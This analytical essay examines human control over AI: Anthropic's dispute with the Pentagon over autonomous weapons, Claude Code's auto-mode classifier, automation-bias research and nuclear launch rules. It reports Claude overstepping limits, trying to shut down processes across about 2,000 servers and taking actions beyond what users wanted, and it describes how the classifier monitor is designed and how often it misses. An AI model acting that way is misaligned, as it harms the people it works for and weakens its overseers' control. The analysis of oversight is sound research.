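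This limit was therefore provisional. It resembled staged authorisation, except that Anthropic did not publish how reliable a model would have to be or name anyone to measure its reliability. The limit on surveillance was firmer, because Amodei objected that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and a more reliable model would not remove that objection.

The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier a say in military operations. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, recalled a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. Joel Thayer, quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued more broadly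 that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Both sides said they did not want Claude running such weapons at the time. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reports. The dispute was largely about who could change that position later. The Pentagon needs the company's consent to remove a limit from a contract, but it can change its own policy alone.

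### Definitions and rival contracts

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy. His definition seems to exclude weapons that a human supervises, which the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" includes, so Anthropic's limit may have been narrower than the public argument suggested. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that Anthropic's contract contained a much wider ban, on all "lethal" or "kinetic" uses, but the court's account of the final positions mentions only the two narrower limits.

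Other companies accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. The table shows what is public about the wording on weapons.

| Company | Limit on autonomous weapons | Who could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Pentagon refused) | No lethal autonomous warfare | The Pentagon, only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | Disputed: OpenAI says the 2026 rules stay in force for its product |
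| Google (as reported) | Not intended for autonomous weapons or target selection "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Probably the Pentagon, since Google has no veto |

OpenAI announced its deal with the Department of War on February 28, 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract's wording is weaker because it applies only where another rule requires human control. The standard in the Pentagon's directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not require a human in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). If the directive never requires human control in the contract's sense, it adds very little to what the clause prohibits.

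OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they existed at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) disputes this. It interprets the sentence citing the 2023 directive as a description of Pentagon policy, not a promise to keep following it. It also argues that "lawful" normally means lawful when someone carries out the contract. In one of its examples, *United States v. Winstar*, savings banks had agreed to comply with applicable regulations, and the Supreme Court held that this included later ones.

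Their reading of the wording is persuasive, but their cases mainly show that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law. They do not show that the Pentagon could never promise a supplier stricter limits than the law requires, and a clearer clause might have made that promise. A clause that froze the 2023 directive would not have secured OpenAI's red line, because the directive lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons.

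OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software, and its staff with security clearances can monitor use. Anthropic had a clearer limit in its policy but no technical way to enforce it, and it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the deal does not provide. Keeping the model in the cloud would stop a drone from running it after losing its radio link, but the model could still choose targets and send them to a drone while the link works. Just Security warns that autonomy may in future lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon.

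The government may also object to those controls. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), NSPM-11 requires contract clauses to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a national security AI system, disable it or materially modify it. Safety software that blocks a military request could violate such a clause.

Google's contract reportedly goes further in the Pentagon's favour. A Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post described a report that Google must help adjust its safety filters at the government's request and has no right to veto lawful operations. Reuters could not verify the report. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised the deal's "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google can still turn down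 individual projects. According to Tom's Hardware, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon challenge on drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by May 1, eight companies had agreed to provide AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. Such competition can loosen limits across an industry even if no company changes its policy, because the buyer can choose the least restrictive supplier.

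### What the courts decided

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential. On February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

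Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of them, along with the contractor ban, as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She noted that Michael had written to Amodei on March 4, after the designation, that "we are very close here", which fits poorly with treating the company as a saboteur. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

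The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

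Neither court ruled on how much control humans should have over a weapon. Anthropic has kept both of its limits, at a cost it estimates in the billions of dollars, but those limits do not bind the companies that replaced it.

### How a coding agent asks for permission

Companies have moved faster in their own products, especially in coding agents, which read a programmer's files, change them and run commands. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test under manual approval, the agent proposes a command and waits for the programmer to approve it, so the human is in the loop for that command.

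The programmer can also approve a whole class of commands by clicking "don't ask again" or by writing an allow-rule. How much control this gives away depends on the rule. Permission to run a tool that tidies the layout of code is narrow, but permission to run any Python program covers almost everything, since such a program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

A third option is to let the agent run without asking for approval while the programmer watches and interrupts if necessary. This puts the human on the loop only while someone is watching, because nobody can stop an individual command in time if the programmer steps away.

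Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it changed files or ran commands. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic added "auto mode", in which another AI model does most of the approving. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. Riskier actions go to a classifier, the model that allows or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the human.

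On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Enterprise customers still had to opt in, though the company planned to switch them too. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps.

OpenAI's Codex also came to ask for approval less often. When OpenAI released the command-line version in April 2025, it asked by default before every edit and command. Later that year, the usual default let the agent edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, and required approval only for leaving the folder or using the network.

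### What users were already doing

Many users had stopped approving each action before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people used Claude Code up to early 2026. According to The Decoder, new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions of experience used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. This suggests that people who stop approving each action may switch to watching. But someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions would probably rise as approvals fall, even if nobody watched more closely.

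The longest turns also became longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so most turns still left people little time to turn to something else.

Anthropic notes that the approval figures cover interactive sessions by people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so they leave out earlier customers and programs that run the agent with no user present. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. Cautious users may have tried the agent and left, which would raise the average even if no individual became more trusting. Anthropic adds that part of the rise may come from users changing the default to give Claude more independence as they learn what it can do.

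Figures on permission prompts suggest that manual approval was weak too. Users accepted 93% of prompts according to the first article on auto mode, and 97% according to the August announcement. Careful reviewers would also accept nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. But by June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

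### Lost control or better use of attention?

To find out how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through the session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

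Adding a person to the classifier would have helped little. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and missed 110.

However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. A developer whose company's database is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

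The case for auto mode is that it saves people's attention for the decisions they think about. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are evidently reading them. A programmer who approves the plan and then checks the finished code may have more control than one who clicks through 100 prompts.

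Checking only at the start and end of a task does not protect against irreversible actions in between. In one session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 server units and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier blocked the commands. If it had missed them, a programmer reviewing the finished code would have found out too late to stop them.

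When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Later tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used artificial attacks and cut the miss rate on these attacks from 12% to 7%.

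Anthropic originally recommended auto mode for people who would otherwise skip permission checks. It wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. Yet the new default mainly affects people who had never changed the old one, and some of them were presumably reading the prompts. Users who had chosen to bypass the checks might see a one-time suggestion to switch, but they could keep their setting. The new default did tighten control in one respect, because auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

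This loosening is better supported than most of those in road or weapons policy, because Anthropic published test results, and poor results could have counted against the change. But Anthropic set no public pass mark beforehand, ran or commissioned the tests itself, and benefits when customers leave its agents running for hours. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but they now have to remember to switch modes to do so.

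Some evidence also suggests that one step led to another. Anthropic gave users' habit of approving almost everything as a reason to stop asking them, so drift in practice helped to justify changing the rule. It could instead have asked fewer but more important questions, and auto mode partly does this by returning to the user after repeated blocks. The October extension has less evidence behind it, because the published data are about Claude Code, but most Claude apps were to get the same default.

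### Autonomy levels for agents

Researchers have proposed scales that would make such changes easier to describe. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time |
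| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only monitor it or switch it off |

Under this scheme, an agent can have a lot of autonomy and still need a user's approval for some actions. A Level 4 user may approve a handful of actions in a day's work, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang list "meaningless approvals" as a problem designers still have to solve. Auto mode is closest to Level 4 but fits it poorly, because the scale describes only what the user does, and in auto mode another AI model does most of the approving.

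Other scales define their levels differently. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent that needs human approval for every consequential action is at A2, the middle of a scale from A0 to A4. A4 is for agents that can also delegate authority to other agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang give two research systems as examples of Level 5. A rule that required "Level 3 or below" would therefore mean little unless it named the scale.

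The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. But it is voluntary, and no regulator or leading AI company is known to have bound itself to any of these scales. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it did not have to classify the change, meet a condition for the new level or seek outside approval.

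## Can human control shrink while the rule stays the same?

A rule can require human approval for years while the people giving it lose actual control, which is called drift in practice. Suppose an analyst approves 20 targets in an eight-hour shift, with 24 minutes for each. If new software proposes 240 targets a shift, the analyst has two minutes for each, even though nobody has amended the rule.

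An approver can lose information and authority as well as time. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), effective oversight depends on power over the outcome, access to the relevant information and fitting intentions. The analyst might have plenty of time but see only a map symbol instead of the video behind it, or might need a colonel's permission to refuse.

### What weakens an approval

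The simplest cause is an increase in the number of decisions each person makes. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps staff identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Much of the saving probably came from work that involved little judgment, such as moving data between systems. But if 20 people decide on as many targets as 2,000 did, each is responsible for about 100 times as many, with far fewer colleagues to notice a mistake.

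Time pressure can make mistakes worse without making them more common. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI estimate beside each image. Half of the images had a time limit. AI help improved the experts' results overall, but they abandoned correct first estimates for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not raise that rate, but it made the experts rely more on the AI. The resulting errors were larger, which a hospital would miss if it only counted errors.

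A good record can also make a reviewer less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Because every radiologist saw 10 correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much of their reliance on the suggestions came from that good record and how much they would have had without it.

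Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested that question directly with 2,784 online workers, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company emissions reports. Half first saw three correct figures and half saw three wrong ones, which made no difference to how well they checked the next seven. But three examples are a much weaker record than a year of good service. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation errors with help that was constantly accurate than with help of varying quality. The person supervising a very reliable machine may therefore be poor at catching its rare mistakes, even if the two together make fewer mistakes than before.

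The last cause is a penalty for delay. One oversight principle in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is that overriding a system should not harm the careers of people who have a target for the number of cases they handle. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum does roughly the opposite by making officials report a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

Even a little extra work can discourage people from rejecting a figure. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. An office that requires written reasons for refusals but not for approvals should expect fewer refusals, both justified and unjustified.

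These causes may reinforce each other. If reviewers rarely refuse anything, a manager may decide the reviewers can handle more cases, and with less time for each they will refuse even less. That would be step-by-step erosion without any new rule, but none of these experiments followed a workplace long enough to observe it. One study that did follow people over time found movement in the other direction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes research by Stevenson (2018), who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to the recommendations of a new risk tool and then drifted back.

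### Experiments with soldiers, doctors and the public

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

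People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Some changes were improvements because the advice was right, so these figures measure reliance rather than error. They suggest that a short introduction to AI could make reviewers rely on it more.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those figures include rounds where the advice was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8% for cadets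 and 18% for the public.

Military training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest. The gap remained after they adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But West Point selects its students, the two surveys were three years apart, and military training was not randomly assigned. The cadets also knew that no one would die if they answered wrong.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the physicians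 who received error-free recommendations, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Because the trial had no group without AI, it can't show whether bad advice misled the physicians or whether they only lacked the benefit of the good advice that the other group received in the same three cases. Either way, they did not catch enough of the errors to do as well as the other group.

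Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their work.

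A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also found no sign that doctors were copying AI output. Notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from notes by doctors who did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. An experiment on participants with nothing at stake is therefore a poor guide to how a surgeon would behave, but it may be a fair guide to how a contractor who clicks through 400 cases a day would.

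### Too little trust

People also reject correct output from machines. When the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. In this case, more human control over the system's output made the result worse.

Doctors may waste good advice in the same way. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to an AI model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have distrusted its answers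 or not known how to ask it good questions.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate the distrust. The researchers counted any unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection, and the number of rounds suggests that they included people who had agreed with the advice from the start. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, which is close to the published total of 516. If so, a cadet who correctly answered "enemy", received the advice "enemy" and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms.

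### Green's case against oversight rules

A rule that requires a human reviewer may do little good if reviewers accept bad advice and reject good advice. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such a rule can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents on this kind of oversight and found that they rarely cited evidence that it works.

Green first argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. London police officers who reviewed live facial recognition matches judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges often depart from risk-assessment tools' recommendations, but typically by detaining people the tool recommended releasing. Green adds that supervising a machine can be harder than doing the task oneself. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then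 ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency that would not let software decide who goes to jail may let it "advise" a judge, even though the advice changes the outcome. Officials can also blame the human overseers when the system fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The same chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that built the system more responsible than the investigators, because they chose to use or sell it.

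This is a serious problem for any tiered policy. If officials apply light scrutiny to a system because a human approves each action, but that human cannot judge the actions, then the tier has reduced human control even though the rule has not changed.

But the first argument is too broad. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer cannot look up the answer. That evidence is less relevant to an operator who can see on a screen that a target is an ambulance. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Such evidence supports the narrower claim that officials should not assume oversight works until someone has checked.

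Green proposes a similar remedy. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review the case before the agency could use the algorithm. He would still ban some uses, because effective oversight of an unjust system would only make it look more respectable.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) consider how such checks might work under the EU's AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to check whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

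The second method measures what matters, but it needs specialists, its results may not apply to other workplaces, and it may have to be repeated after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. But a reviewer who approves everything can easily pass the checklist and so avoid the experiment. Experiments in randomly chosen workplaces would be more likely to find that reviewer.

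Better design can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

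The traffic light came from three other AI models, so some of the checking had moved from the physician to additional software. That may be better for patients on balance. But physicians who learn to follow the light without reading the case would exercise less control than before, and a trial with six cases is too short to show whether physicians develop that habit.

### Patriot, Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

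Outsiders rarely see the records of military cases. The best documented case is the Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in two friendly-fire accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to failures in the system's tracking and its identification of friendly aircraft, combined with human errors. They add that established practice favoured the automatic settings.

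The Patriot crews were supposed to supervise, and they failed to. This does not prove that supervision weakened over time, because the army may have favoured the automatic settings from the beginning. Proving that it weakened would require evidence that crews had once checked more carefully.

How Israel's military used Lavender in Gaza is disputed. The system searched databases of suspected combatants and recommended targets. Early reports said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, which would leave human approval in place but make it nearly worthless. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

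Their account rests on one newspaper article, and they do not examine the controversy further. The account also would not show that human control was strong. Suppose commanders accept targets that the software rates 70% likely to be combatants, where they previously required 90%. Operators may spend just as long on each target, but more of the people they approve as targets will be civilians. Because commanders chose the lower threshold, this would be a change in authorisation rather than a lapse of attention, even if the public rule stayed the same.

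In Ukraine, enemy jamming can end human control in the middle of an attack. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Just Security reports that the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate by themselves. A human had chosen the target group, as the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires, but once the link failed, the operator could no longer call off the attack if, for example, a fire engine drove up to the aircraft.

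The same rule can leave the operator with a lot of control when jamming is light and very little when it is heavy. There are no public figures on how often the Ukrainian drones finished an attack without a link. Russia's V2U drone reportedly goes further and selects targets without an operator, though that description comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

The largest reported use of AI in American targeting has been in the 2026 war with Iran. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that US Central Command used Maven to give senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That average of one every 86 seconds doesn't measure how long people took to approve each attack, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some of the targets weeks earlier.

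Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. If so, a careful officer with an hour to review the strike might also have approved it, unless someone questioned the label. The reported cause does not require any error by an AI model, but it shows why review time alone is a poor measure of control.

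The Pentagon told NOTUS that it ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This may be true, but the department decides which decisions are critical, and we can't tell from the statement how much the human knew. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI targeting and protecting civilians.

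Any fair comparison has to include the mistakes people make without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, so he authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos still thinks a human should make lethal decisions in close combat, because software cannot judge intent in such confusion. But he concedes that a system that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome.

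### A capable drone that waits for approval

Anduril's Altius drones can find targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm, but they reportedly wait for an operator's approval. If so, the ability to act alone did not by itself move them into a less controlled tier.

This counts against the simplest version of the cost argument, in which an organisation soon removes the person once it has paid for a machine that can do the whole job. Just Security notes similar restraint with earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, another attack drone. They could pursue a selected target after losing their link, but operators still mostly piloted them and gave up control only in the final dive.

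The Altius evidence is thin because it comes from a 2023 interview with the manufacturer's chief executive. Anduril also promotes teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator". If requests for permission arrive from ten drones at once, that operator may have to choose between reading each one and keeping up with the battle. Human approval would then be a weaker check, even though the tier would be the same.

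### Records that would reveal drift

An organisation that wants to detect drift could record how long each decision takes, how often reviewers refuse, and how many errors they catch. The refusal rate is the easiest of these to collect, but also the easiest to misread. The table gives an invented example of two offices that each review 1,000 recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
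| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Recommendations refused | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong ones refused | 9 | 1 |
| Correct ones refused | 1 | 9 |
| Errors that get through | 1 | 99 |

Both offices refuse 1% of recommendations, but the reviewers in Office A catch 90% of the errors, while those in Office B do no better than if they had refused ten cases at random. The refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show how well people review. The high approval rates for coding agents could not prove that users were careless, and a reviewer could refuse 200 recommendations and still miss most of the wrong ones. Some European guidance treats frequent agreement with the machine as a sign that the human is not really involved. Green objects that this encourages overrides without making them any better.

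*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends measuring both the errors people catch and the correct output they leave alone. If only caught errors counted, a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything. In the paper's example, Office A wrongly refuses one of 990 correct recommendations and Office B wrongly refuses nine of 900.

Calculating either figure requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses how hard this can be in hiring, where the law may not define a fair outcome precisely enough to show that the software biased the reviewer. It can also be hard after an air strike, because people may never find out who was in the building.

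One solution is to plant cases with known answers, as Anthropic did when it showed testers a dangerous command. An army could do this in exercises, where a mistaken approval harms nobody. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 70% and 90%. If they catch only 25 of 50 six months later, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even if they still refuse real cases at the same rate. Planted errors should be rare and realistic, because reviewers who expect a test will be more alert than usual.

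Where there is no agreed right answer, reviewers could record their own decision on a sample of cases before seeing the machine's recommendation. The organisation could then see how often the recommendation changes their minds and ask other experts whether the changes were improvements. Green cites research in which making a preliminary decision led people to use algorithms better, so this check might also reduce the problem it measures.

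Time per decision is most useful as a minimum for judging whether a review took place. Nobody can read a ten-page file in four seconds, so a record of four-second approvals is strong evidence that nobody read the files. Longer times are weaker evidence of how well people reviewed them. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on items whether they got them right or wrong.

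Reviewers also cannot reject decisions they never see. If software flags 50 suspicious benefit claims out of 10,000, a perfect review of those 50 will not find an error among the other 9,950. Auditors need to check a random sample of the unflagged cases too. Kahn and colleagues could not measure this kind of error because their participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

To help show whether people can still refuse in practice, records could track how often superiors reversed refusals, how much extra work each refusal caused, and whether people who often refused lost shifts or promotions. An operator who refused three strikes and was overruled each time may stop refusing, and every later approval will look like agreement.

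## Which human-control lines have held, and why?

Human control over nuclear launch is the strongest evidence that such lines can hold. The American and Soviet militaries used computers to detect attacks and plan strikes for most of the Cold War, but no government is publicly known to have let a machine decide to launch. Since 2022, several governments have made the requirement for human control more explicit.

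### The nuclear launch decision

| Date | Step | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review, and a joint paper by the United States, Britain and France | Human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | Policy |
| November 2024 | Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
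| December 2024 | US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a statute |
| June 2026 | Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 | No AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | A prohibition, if Congress enacts it |

The prohibition in the last row revives a bipartisan proposal from 2023, according to the Arms Control Association. The American rule grew stronger over these four years, moving from policy towards binding law.

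But the later versions are narrower. The 2022 policy covered actions that inform a decision, which would include warning of an attack. The 2024 statement and the 2026 bill cover only the decision itself. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had also proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons in a separate bill, but the Senate committee left it out. If software drew up the list of targets and the president ordered a strike based on it, the president would still have made the launch decision.

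The gap is even larger for warning systems. Suppose a system detects every real attack but also raises one false alarm every ten years, and that a real attack comes once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years there would be 101 alarms, 100 of them false. A president who launched on these alarms because the system never missed an attack would nearly always be wrong. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five.

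AI could make false alarms of a nuclear attack rarer by comparing satellite, radar and intelligence data. But officers who have never seen the system make a mistake could be less likely to question the false alarms that remain. A president might have ten minutes to decide whether to launch, using a summary written by software, and this would still comply with a rule that a human must make the decision.

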